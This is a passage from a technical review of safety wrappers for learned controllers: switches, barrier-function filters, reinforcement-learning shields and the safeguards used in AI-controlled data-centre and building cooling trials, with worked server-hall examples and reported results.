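The third method, gatekeeper, runs the same test for many possible switching times and keeps the latest one that passes. Suppose a car's fallback is to move to an empty lane two lanes over, while another car is passing in the lane between. Switching in a twentieth of a second would cause a collision, so model predictive shielding rejects the learned controller's command. If the learned controller can safely stay in its own lane until the other car has passed, gatekeeper lets it continue.

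Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the learned controller at every state where model predictive shielding does. They prove the same for states where the backup barrier function makes no correction, except possibly at the edge of that region. They also simulated two tasks, with five trials of each, using an ordinary unverified controller in place of the learned one. One task was the lane-change problem. In the other, a robot had to get through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept along it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could shelter in a side pocket.

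| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: controller's command unchanged | 28.8% of the time | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Corridor: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Corridor: average computing time | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms, or 1.30 ms in parallel |
| Road: controller's command unchanged | 60.8% of the time | 67.5% | 100% |
| Road: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
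| Road: average computing time | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms, or 2.97 ms in parallel |

In the corridor, the first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot went there once, let the obstacle pass and continued to the goal.

In these percentages, a slight correction to a command counts as much as a complete takeover, which puts the backup barrier function at a disadvantage. Its failure to reach the goal in the corridor is therefore stronger evidence against it than its low percentage. Dimitra Panagou, a co-author of the review, also helped create gatekeeper.

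Gatekeeper's advantage depends on predicting further ahead. In the corridor it simulated the controller for up to ten seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for model predictive shielding. Predicting a neural network's behaviour for that long requires running it repeatedly on simulated measurements, and the forecast of the obstacle must also stay accurate over that time. Kim and colleagues note that with a short horizon or few candidate switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. A poor fallback or an inaccurate model limits all three methods.

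### Choosing between a filter and a switch

Filters and switches can protect nearly the same region. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle whose controller kept accelerating towards an obstacle. The switch went abruptly from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter changed the command gradually and was slightly more cautious. A filter is most useful if the plant often operates near its limits and the learned controller's commands there are still worth following.

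The Robotarium is a laboratory where outside users run their own code on a swarm of small robots. Its operators want each experiment to follow the user's program as closely as possible, so they use barrier functions to correct only the movements that would cause collisions. They plan with a simple model of the robots' motion, which makes a valid barrier function easy to find.

Both switches and filters can chatter, or change the command rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switches, whereas Jäger and colleagues argued in 2026 that filters chatter near the boundary because small fluctuations turn the safety condition on and off. In the hall, a thermometer error that flickers by 0.1 degrees around a switching threshold can make the command jump between no cooling and full cooling. In a filter, the same flicker changes the required cooling by only 0.01 when α = 0.1, but by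 0.5 when α = 5. A filter tuned to intervene very late therefore loses much of its smoothness. A switch can avoid chattering with a minimum fallback time, like the delivery robot's.

A filter also has to solve its program on time at every step. This is usually easy for a small quadratic program, and sometimes a formula gives the answer. But Jäger and colleagues point out that if the command doesn't enter the plant's equation linearly, the program may be non-convex, which makes its worst-case computing time hard to bound. Predictive filters must optimise a whole sequence of commands. In the review by Kim and colleagues, the backup barrier function took about eight times as long as model predictive shielding in the corridor and over ten times as long on the road. For a small processor with a strict deadline, a switch that checks a stored set is the safer choice. Using a filter also adds its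 solver to the software that engineers must trust.

The smallest correction does not always produce sensible behaviour. If a robot heads straight for a round obstacle and its goal is directly behind the obstacle, the filter may cancel the forward motion without adding any sideways motion, leaving the robot stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, endless cycles and unbounded paths.

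A similar problem arises if the learned controller fails completely. If its output gets stuck at zero cooling, the filter holds the hall just below 32 °C indefinitely, with almost no margin for a further fault. A switch that stays with the fallback controller would cool the hall and give the operators time to investigate.

So and colleagues combine switching with correction. Their switch alone chattered near its threshold, so they added a quadratic program that corrects commands before the plant reaches it. The fallback takes over if the program has no solution or the remaining margin against disturbances falls to the threshold. This design needs both a valid barrier function and a trustworthy fallback, so it takes more work to verify. Hobbs and colleagues advise against any runtime assurance if a simple controller would do the job or engineers can verify the main one exhaustively, because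 the extra components cost money, can fail and give attackers more to target.

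## 2017 to 2026: shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the controller, called an agent, has to try poor actions to learn that they are poor. An agent training on the real server hall might turn off the cooling at 31 °C because it had never done so before. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, consider this risk unacceptable in energy systems. They found that researchers rarely ran agents on real equipment, and did so mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

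Most agents train in simulators, where a crash does no damage. But Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, note that such agents can perform badly when they move to real machines. An agent that keeps learning on the real machine can't rely on penalties to prevent accidents, because it discovers a penalty only by having the accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe using runtime assurance during training as well, where it is often called a shield.

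### A game against the plant

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, formally published in 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute a shield before training begins. The designer supplies a safety rule and a rough model of the plant.

The rule is written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 4) requires the level to stay below 4 forever. The notation can also express rules about sequences of actions. In an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, the inflow valve of a hot-water tank must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Half of that rule is

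G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The model lists the plant's possible responses to each action, but not their probabilities. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and an adversarial environment picks any response the model allows. It first deletes every state that breaks the rule. It then repeatedly deletes any state in which every controller action allows a response that leads to a deleted state, until no more states can be deleted. The remaining states, called the winning region, are the discrete counterpart of the recoverable set. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in this region.

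Suppose the server hall's temperature has levels 0 to 4, and level 4 is forbidden. Cooling takes effect one step after it is ordered. The level may rise by one per step while cooling is inactive, but never rises while it is active. A state therefore consists of the level and whether cooling is active, so there are ten states.

The algorithm first deletes the two states at level 4. It then deletes level 3 with cooling inactive, because the hall may reach level 4 before newly ordered cooling acts. The next pass finds nothing to delete, so seven states remain:

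| Level | Cooling inactive now | Cooling active now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The agent may order cooling on or off | On or off |
| 2 | On only | On or off |
| 3 | Already lost | On only |
| 4 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The shield forbids ordering "off" at level 2 with cooling inactive and at level 3 with cooling active. In either state, that order could leave the hall at level 3 without cooling.

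The tank's shield works in the same way but has to account for effects further ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and may gain two litres a second while the valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. This limit came from solving a game with 602 states rather than from the designers, and computing the shield took less than a second.

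Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some plant that fits the model. The shield's guarantee also holds only for plants that fit the model. If the real plant does something the model rules out, this counts as a win for the controller in the computation, and the guarantee no longer applies from then on.

### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

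A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. At level 2 with cooling inactive, a pre-shield would offer only "on", while a post-shield would let the agent choose "off" and then replace it with "on". Only a post-shield can protect a finished controller that was not designed to work with a shield, because a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can choose from a restricted list.

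Replacing an unsafe action complicates learning, because the agent chose one action and the plant carried out another. If the agent credits its unsafe choice with the reward that followed, it has no reason to stop making that choice. If it is punished instead, it learns to avoid the choice, but its final policy (the rule by which it picks actions) may still include unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

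In their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded one never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later reported that an unshielded agent spent only 74 per cent of its time in the game's winning region. The rest of the time, it was bound to run out of oxygen, even if it had some left.

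### When every action carries some risk

The original shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If the hall's chiller might fail at any moment, no action is perfectly safe and the winning region is empty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore compares each action with the safest one available. In one form of the test, the shield permits an action if

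δ × (risk after the action) ≤ lowest achievable risk,

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest achievable risk. The shield stores its values in a table, so an operator can change δ while the system runs.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed threshold instead, such as a 5 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. They define the risk of taking action a in state s as

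risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, P is the probability of reaching it, and p is the lowest probability of a violation from there. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

The weakness is in p, which assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after this one action. Suppose every step offers an action with a 4 per cent chance of disaster. A shield with a 5 per cent threshold permits it every time, and after 20 steps the chance of disaster is

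1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56 per cent.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the usual probabilistic shields, which judge each step separately, do not guarantee any limit on total risk. They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe policy.

To prove this, suppose a coin toss sends the plant to one of two states, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the rule allows a 50 per cent chance of failure. A policy that takes the fatal action only after heads obeys the rule, and so does one that takes it only after tails. A shield that leaves both policies alone must permit the fatal action in both states, because it observes only the side that came up. It therefore also permits a policy that always takes the fatal action, which breaks the rule.

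A safe shield must therefore interfere with some safe policies. Heck and colleagues build shields that track the history and gradually permit more while keeping the total risk below the limit. In their experiments, these shields were significantly more permissive than others with the same guarantee. The main drawback is that the shields may need a large record of past situations and actions before they permit much.

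### Cutting a continuous plant into cells

A shield needs a finite list of states, but temperatures and speeds vary continuously. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) and *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) divide each variable's range into intervals, which splits the state space into a grid of rectangular cells. A cell initially counts as safe only if it lies entirely within the safe region. *Uppaal Coshy* includes a proof that a shield for the grid also works for the continuous plant.

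The grid makes the shield more cautious. Suppose each step lasts four minutes, each level spans two degrees, and level 4 starts at 32 °C. Without cooling, the hall warms by two degrees, or exactly one level, per step. When cooling is inactive, the shield then forbids "off" from 28 °C, the same threshold the Simplex formula gives for a four-minute check and a four-minute delay. If each level spans three degrees instead, level 2 starts at 26 °C and the shield forbids "off" from there. The agent can no longer choose "off" between 26 and 28 °C because the shield has to treat a hall at 26.1 °C as if it were at 28.9 °C.

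A vague model can similarly make the shield forbid safe actions. At 31 °C with full cooling active, the shield forbids "off" because the model predicts only that the level will not rise. The hall would actually cool to 29 °C during the step, leaving time to order cooling again. With a more precise model, the shield would permit the action.

Smaller cells reduce this caution, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Bak and colleagues found for grids of simulations. Pranger and Könighofer keep the model small by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. The model for the hall's shield, for example, can omit the price of electricity even if the agent uses it. Choosing what to leave out takes expertise, and they say that difficult modelling and poor software have kept shields out of ordinary reinforcement learning. Their library, TempestPy, connects shields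 to standard training software, but the user generally still has to write the model.

A designer may also not know the plant's parameters. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts with loose bounds on them, which make the shield very cautious, and relaxes the shield as measurements narrow the bounds.

For systems with many variables, researchers have used neural networks instead of computing the safe set exactly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) say in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the standard exact method for finding the largest safe set does not scale beyond six continuous variables. Their simulated car had more than 40 measurements, so they trained one network to judge which states were safe and another to act as the fallback. A filter that relied on the first network reduced violations but did not eliminate them. A second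 filter simulated the fallback until the car stopped, and it had no violations in two tasks with five training runs each. The simulation restored the guarantee because a stopped car is safe, whatever mistakes the networks make. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for systems with many variables, states that its safety proof "is not a guarantee for the deployed controller" because the filter is only approximate.

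### Agents that come to depend on the wrapper

An agent that always trains with a shield may never learn to stay safe without one. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 agents in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They compared Simplex switches with filters based on barrier conditions, and stored safety boundaries with ones found by simulating the fallback. Some agents received a penalty whenever the shield intervened, and others trained without a shield. They repeated each combination with ten random starting points and tested the trained agents with the shield on and off.

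They found that agents sometimes become dependent. The table shows the share of docking attempts that succeeded for agents trained with a switch that simulates its fallback. All the agents used PPO, an algorithm that learns from the actions of its current policy.

| Task and training | Wrapper on | Wrapper off |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no punishment | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, punishment | 73% | 46% |
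| 3D docking, no punishment | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, punishment | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum agents trained in these two ways succeeded every time, with or without the wrapper. Results for docking varied widely between agents trained in the same way, so whether an agent came to depend on the wrapper was partly due to chance. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely but did not eliminate it.

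Agents can also depend on the wrapper even when removing it barely changes their success rate. With a stored boundary instead of a simulated one, unpunished agents docked in two dimensions 85 per cent of the time with the wrapper and 83 per cent without it. But without the wrapper, they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. Punished agents broke one on only about one step per attempt, and docked 89 per cent of the time.

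Hamilton and colleagues found that switches with stored boundaries produced the best agents. They suggest that a switch leaves the agent more room to explore because it waits until the last moment to intervene, while a filter starts correcting earlier. The worst approach was to record the wrapper's corrected action as if the agent had chosen it. In two-dimensional docking with a stored-boundary switch, no PPO agent trained this way docked. The docking results for a second algorithm, SAC, are less informative because its agents rarely succeeded at the two-dimensional task with any kind of training.

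Training without a wrapper and punishing violations was the most reliable method across all the experiments. If training is entirely in simulation, a wrapper may therefore be unnecessary until deployment. On real equipment, this method would allow violations during training, and Hamilton and colleagues recommend a wrapper with punishment there.

### Keeping the filter or removing it

An agent's dependence on its filter matters less if the filter is never removed. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent can then learn to perform as well as the best safe controller, provided the filter blocks only actions that would take the system out of the largest safe set. Such a filter leaves safe policies unchanged and makes unsafe ones safe, so the best filtered policy is also the best safe policy. The proof assumes a perfect filter and a plant whose behaviour does not change. In the car experiments, agents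 trained with imperfect filters still scored at least as well as those trained without one.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, and calls this critical. The filter's corrections are part of the agent's training environment, so the agent learns tactics that avoid triggering them. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the wrapper and its penalty from training shortened the average wait on three simulated plants, from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds in the worst case. Because both were removed together, the experiment cannot show which had helped.

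Adding a filter only after training can also cause problems. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a filter based on barrier functions often pushed a robot into unfamiliar situations, from which its controller struggled to recover. A filter that slowed the robot without moving it off its planned path had a 37 per cent higher success rate.

Other researchers want the agent to work without a shield eventually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent will be "overly reliant" on its shield if the shield suddenly disappears. The remedy is to apply the shield less and less often, so that the agent gradually experiences the consequences of its mistakes. This is suitable only for plants where those mistakes are tolerable.

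In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a filter only in simulated training, together with a reward for respecting its limits. A humanoid robot trained this way then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. They removed it because humanoids have little computing time to spare and their estimates of their own state are noisy. But the robot's success is evidence only about the conditions they tested. As *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains, a shield's guarantee applies to the corrected actions, so it does not cover a policy that runs without the shield.

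## 2018 to 2026: AI control of data-centre cooling

In 2018 Google gave neural networks direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. Plant operators specified the limits, and the existing rule-based control software remained ready to take over. These safeguards did not use a barrier function or a game against a model.

### From advice to direct control

The project's first system made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. One group of networks predicted the data centre's future energy efficiency. Two more groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a test on a live site, the system cut cooling energy use by 40 per cent.

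Staff vetted each of the AI's recommendations and carried it out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned some useful practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but that the work took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether the system could make the same savings without them. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, said automation also allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes (VentureBeat, *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems*, 2018).

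Direct control removed the person who had looked at every command before it reached the plant, so software had to do that job.

### One five-minute cycle

The system that Gamble and Gao describe repeats the same steps every five minutes:

1. A program in the cloud collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
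3. The program discards actions whose effects it cannot predict confidently and actions that would break a list of limits written by the operators. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. It sends this action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of limits.
5. If the action passes, the local system carries it out.

The two checks have different weaknesses. The cloud program can reject a command because of its predicted effects, but a learned model makes the prediction. The local check applies its own limits, so it can stop a bad command even if the model is wrong or the cloud software has a bug. If the server hall's local system never accepted a cooling level below 0.4, for example, it would reject a command to turn the cooling off. But a limit this simple would also allow a command of 0.4 when the hall was already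 at 32 °C and needed 0.5.

Google and DeepMind listed eight safety mechanisms, most of which have a close relative in earlier designs.

| Mechanism | What it does | Closest relative |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions that the networks are not confident about | None in the original Simplex |
| Two-layer verification | Checks the chosen action in the cloud and again on site | A decision module that vets commands |
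| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the plant in contact | The heartbeat signal |
| Continuous monitoring | Checks that the AI is keeping to the safety limits | A decision module that checks the plant's state |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit | The switch to the fallback |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | ASTM's requirement that switching cause no harmful jolt |
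| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when the AI is not in control | The fallback controller |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the AI at any time | The pilot's off switch in Auto GCAS |

Google's failover comes later than a Simplex switch, because it responds to a limit that the AI has already broken. It can work just as well if the operators set this limit far enough inside the one that matters. In the server hall, with checks every five minutes and a four-minute cooling delay, a failover at 27.5 °C would protect the 32 °C limit just as the Simplex rule does. A failover at 32 °C would be too late, because the hall could reach 36.5 °C before the cooling took effect. Gamble and Gao do not say how much margin the operators left.

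### Savings within a narrower range

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent. These figures compare the energy needed per unit of cooling with the plant's record before AI control. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to training data, which increased from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They averaged performance over twelve months, which evens out seasonal differences, but a comparison with the past can't rule out other causes, such as changes to the equipment.

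The system made these savings in a narrow operating range. Its designers chose to give up some energy savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

In the server hall, limiting the learned controller's commands lets it safely keep control at higher temperatures. The 27.5 °C threshold assumes that the controller might turn the cooling off completely. If the local system never accepts a cooling command below 0.4, the hall can warm by at most 0.1 °C a minute, or 0.9 °C in the nine minutes before the fallback takes effect. The controller could then safely keep control up to 31.1 °C, provided that the cooling equipment works and the computers produce no more heat than expected.

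### Forecasts with a safety margin

The 2018 post explains its mechanisms only briefly. Luo and colleagues ran trials of a similar algorithm in two commercial buildings, and their paper gives much more detail.

The learned controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. An action constraint might cap a chiller's water-temperature setpoint. A program can enforce this with certainty because it only has to check the command. An observation constraint might require the water in the main supply pipe to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). Whether a command satisfies it depends on the building, the weather and the equipment, so the program has to predict the temperature.

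For each decision, the program generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the action constraints. Ten neural networks then evaluated every candidate. They had the same structure but started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order, so they disagreed most where the data gave them little guidance. For a constraint with an upper limit, each network predicted the highest value the sensor would show in the next 15 minutes. The program kept the candidate only if

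μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution.

Suppose the limit is 27 °C and three candidates have the forecasts below.

| Forecast (μ ± σ) | μ + 2σ | Result with α = 2 | μ + σ | Result with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8 ± 0.4 °C | 26.6 °C | Kept | 26.2 °C | Kept |
| 26.5 ± 0.4 °C | 27.3 °C | Rejected | 26.9 °C | Kept |
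| 25.0 ± 1.2 °C | 27.4 °C | Rejected | 26.2 °C | Kept |

With α = 2, only the first remains. The third is rejected despite having the coolest forecast, because the networks' predictions for it differ too much. Luo and colleagues used α = 1 in the trials, which would have kept all three.

The program usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explored instead, favouring candidates with uncertain energy use to get more informative data. It explored only among candidates that had passed the constraint filter.

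This filter gives much weaker protection than a proved safe set. The standard deviation measures only how much the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. The equipment also aged and the chillers' sensors drifted, so a model could become less accurate from one month to the next.

In an early version, the networks learned to predict the future from the building's current state and ignored the proposed action, because the old rule-based controller had rarely varied its commands. A filter built on such a model can't distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones, although the model's forecasts look accurate on past data. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They fixed it by choosing each network's inputs more carefully. They also trained only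 on data collected while the learned controller was running, even though they had about ten times as much from the old one.

The building filter forecast only 15 minutes ahead and, unlike the predictive filters of Wabersich and Zeilinger, had no terminal set, so it could accept a command that caused trouble after 20 minutes. This mattered most for turning chillers on and off, because a chiller was not supposed to do either more than once in two hours. Before turning one off, the controller would have had to know that the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. The researchers wrote rules for this decision instead of leaving it to the neural networks.

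### When the limits left no permitted action

The facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly. They could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable but found it hard to list every rule in advance. One temperature limit was a nested formula of minimums and maximums that combined live measurements with values the managers could change.

Sometimes the constraints together ruled out every action. Suppose a chiller's setpoint is 9 °C, one constraint requires at most 7 °C when the building is busy, and another allows a change of only one degree at a time. Each constraint is sensible, but when the building is busy, no setpoint satisfies both. When Luo and colleagues found such a conflict, they worked with Trane to determine which constraints the building needed. They also compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the old rules, and several times found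 that the constraints forbade something the old rules did routinely.

The building went back to its old rules until someone fixed the conflict. It also did so automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, and staff on either side could turn the controller off. The learned controller could resume only after a Trane operator flipped a switch. Requiring a manual restart prevents rapid switching back and forth and gives people a chance to find the cause before the fault recurs, but it also increases the savings lost to each false alarm.

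The trials lasted three months at each of two sites, a university chiller plant that served several buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and the old rules ran each plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This is stronger evidence of a saving than Google's comparison with past performance, particularly because engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials.

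The learned controller met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Both broke some limits that the researchers had set too tightly. The trials suggest that the safeguards kept the buildings about as well controlled as usual, but did not prevent every violation. The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to its capacity and had the least spare cooling to correct a mistake.

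### Controllers with fewer safeguards

Google researchers also tested a simpler learned model in a large data centre. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018), a program controlled the fans and water valves of the units that blow cold air onto the server floor. It first varied the controls at random for about three hours to learn how the room responded. It kept each fan and valve within a range taken from past operation and limited how far each could move in one step. It then fitted a linear model to the results and used the model to plan new commands every 30 seconds.

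These hard limits applied only to the commands. For temperature and air pressure, the planner used only a penalty that grew with their distance from the targets. Lazic and colleagues estimate that the method could save about 9 per cent of the cost of cooling the server floor, partly by running the floor slightly closer to its limits. With the same temperature targets as the existing controllers, it saved 6 per cent.

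Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a neural network in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. They trained the network only on 15 to 20 months of operating records, without a simulator or experiments in the live rooms. Every five minutes, it set the fan speed and valve opening of up to 11 cooling units.

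Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the researchers observed no violation of the safety limits. They report a 14 to 21 per cent reduction in the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to that of the servers. The figure excludes the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water, although the researchers found no noticeable effect on them. In one room, the units drew about 20 kilowatts instead of 24, while the servers drew about 550.

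Zhan and colleagues describe neither a filter that checks each command nor an automatic switch to a fallback. A server in the data centre wrote the network's commands directly to the cooling units. The main protection was in the training, where the network lost reward as the air in front of the servers approached or exceeded 25 °C. For each sensor, the penalty was proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − 25)),

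where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. This comes to 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. The penalty rises smoothly through the limit, so breaking the limit is expensive but not forbidden, and a large enough energy saving could outweigh it. The researchers acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

The data centre's operator also reduced the risk by letting the network control only four units in each room at first, then six, and finally all of them. While ordinary controllers still ran the other units, they could partly make up for the network's mistakes, but this protection ended once the network controlled the whole room.

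The system also averaged the network's last five commands and sent the result to the equipment. Averaging prevents sudden jumps but slows the response in an emergency. Suppose the controller in the server hall has kept the cooling off and now calls for full cooling. The equipment would receive a command for 20% of full cooling, then 40%, reaching 100% only after 20 minutes. Even without a delay in the chilled water, the hall would warm by another two degrees before it began to cool. A Simplex switch would bypass the averaging and command full cooling at once.

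The absence of violations is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is less than three months. If violations happened at random at a constant rate, a clean record of that length would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to 13 violations a year. The researchers also compared controllers on a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C. Their network kept to the limit in every six-hour run, while two other learned controllers controlled temperature poorly. The clean record is therefore good evidence about this particular network, but it gives little indication of what would have happened with a worse one, because the design had nothing to catch a network's mistakes.

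### What operators have disclosed since

Meta has used AI since 2021 to set how much air flows into its data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20 per cent of fan energy and 4 per cent of water in one pilot region. According to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. Its engineers built a physics-based simulator for the learning program because a bad decision in a live data centre could disrupt operations. The savings figures don't measure how often staff or a fallback had to intervene.

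In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba propose using a simulator during operation as well. The simulator is a digital twin, continually corrected with live measurements. Several learned controllers propose actions, and the twin simulates the effect of each. If an action would break a safety limit, the system replaces it with the nearest safe action, as a safety filter does. An engineer can then approve the best candidate, change it or choose a more conservative controller.

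The researchers report an energy saving of 4.09 per cent with no violations, measured in a digital twin of a real data centre, not in the data centre itself. For the quantities they checked, the twin's predictions differed from the real plant's measurements by less than 3 per cent on average. That average describes ordinary operation, and the error could be larger for unusual commands, which are the ones where the filter matters most.

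Zhang and colleagues also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. They attribute the decline mainly to growing awareness that AI can introduce new kinds of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand. Requiring human approval may help with this, but it restores some of the work that led Google's operators to ask for automation.

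Trials on real equipment remain uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of data-centre control, including some that schedule computing work rather than control cooling. Eighteen used only simulation, and five involved physical hardware or a working facility. The counts are approximate because the reviewers classified the studies from their abstracts.

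### Unproved limits on a slow plant

Google's system and the building trials are structured like Simplex, but neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues give a proven recoverable set. Their evidence for the old rules is years of ordinary use, much as it was for the Boeing 747 control laws that Sha described. In the building trials, the old rules sometimes broke the limits, so nobody could have proved that the rules always kept within those limits.

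The decision logic is also less independent than in Simplex. In the building trials, the filter and the choice of action relied on the same ten networks, so one error in what they had learned could make a harmful action look safe and efficient. Any argument that the plant is safe even when the learned model is wrong has to rest on the action constraints, the local system's checks and the old rules, which did not depend on the networks' forecasts.

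Such an argument is easier to make because temperatures change slowly, which Abdi and colleagues contrasted with the behaviour of aircraft. Suppose the learned controller sets the server hall's cooling at 0.4 when it needs 0.5. The hall would take 50 minutes to warm from 27 to 32 °C, during which the system would take ten more sets of measurements. A monitor or an operator would have several chances to notice the trend and restore full cooling. In addition, many building limits concern comfort or efficiency, and Luo and colleagues note that small violations of the observation constraints were acceptable.

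Operators could turn this informal argument into a Simplex-style guarantee if they knew the most heat the computers can produce, the least cooling the local system allows, and the longest delay before the fallback takes effect. The calculation that gave 31.1 °C for the server hall uses only these quantities and the time between checks. The calculation would be much harder for a real data centre, which has many rooms and machines that affect each other, but it would not have to involve the neural network.

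Newer computers may leave a controller less time to react. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) models the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer that draws between 8 and 30 megawatts. Frontier's heat output can change rapidly with the workload, and its cooling loops respond within minutes. A controller that decides every five minutes could miss much of such a change.

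Frontier's existing controls allow for this with a large margin. They pump 2.9 times as much water as the computer needs to stay within its temperature limit. In the simulation, reducing the flow and adjusting the water temperature saved 30.1 per cent of the cooling system's energy. Limiting how quickly the equipment could change its settings reduced the saving only to 27.8 per cent. Keeping the spare flow would reduce it more, because much of the possible saving comes from pumping less water. With the water supplied at a constant temperature, the present flow could absorb 2.9 times as much heat before the water leaving the computer got too hot. At the minimum flow, any increase in heat would break the limit until the pumps increased the flow. Jadhav and Liu designed their model for steady conditions, so their savings do not account for the energy needed to keep enough spare flow for a sudden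 jump in heat.

Research on learned control is less advanced for liquid cooling than for air cooling. Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, attribute this to a lack of realistic test environments, and built a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system to provide one.

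## 2019 to 2026: fallbacks for neural-network controllers

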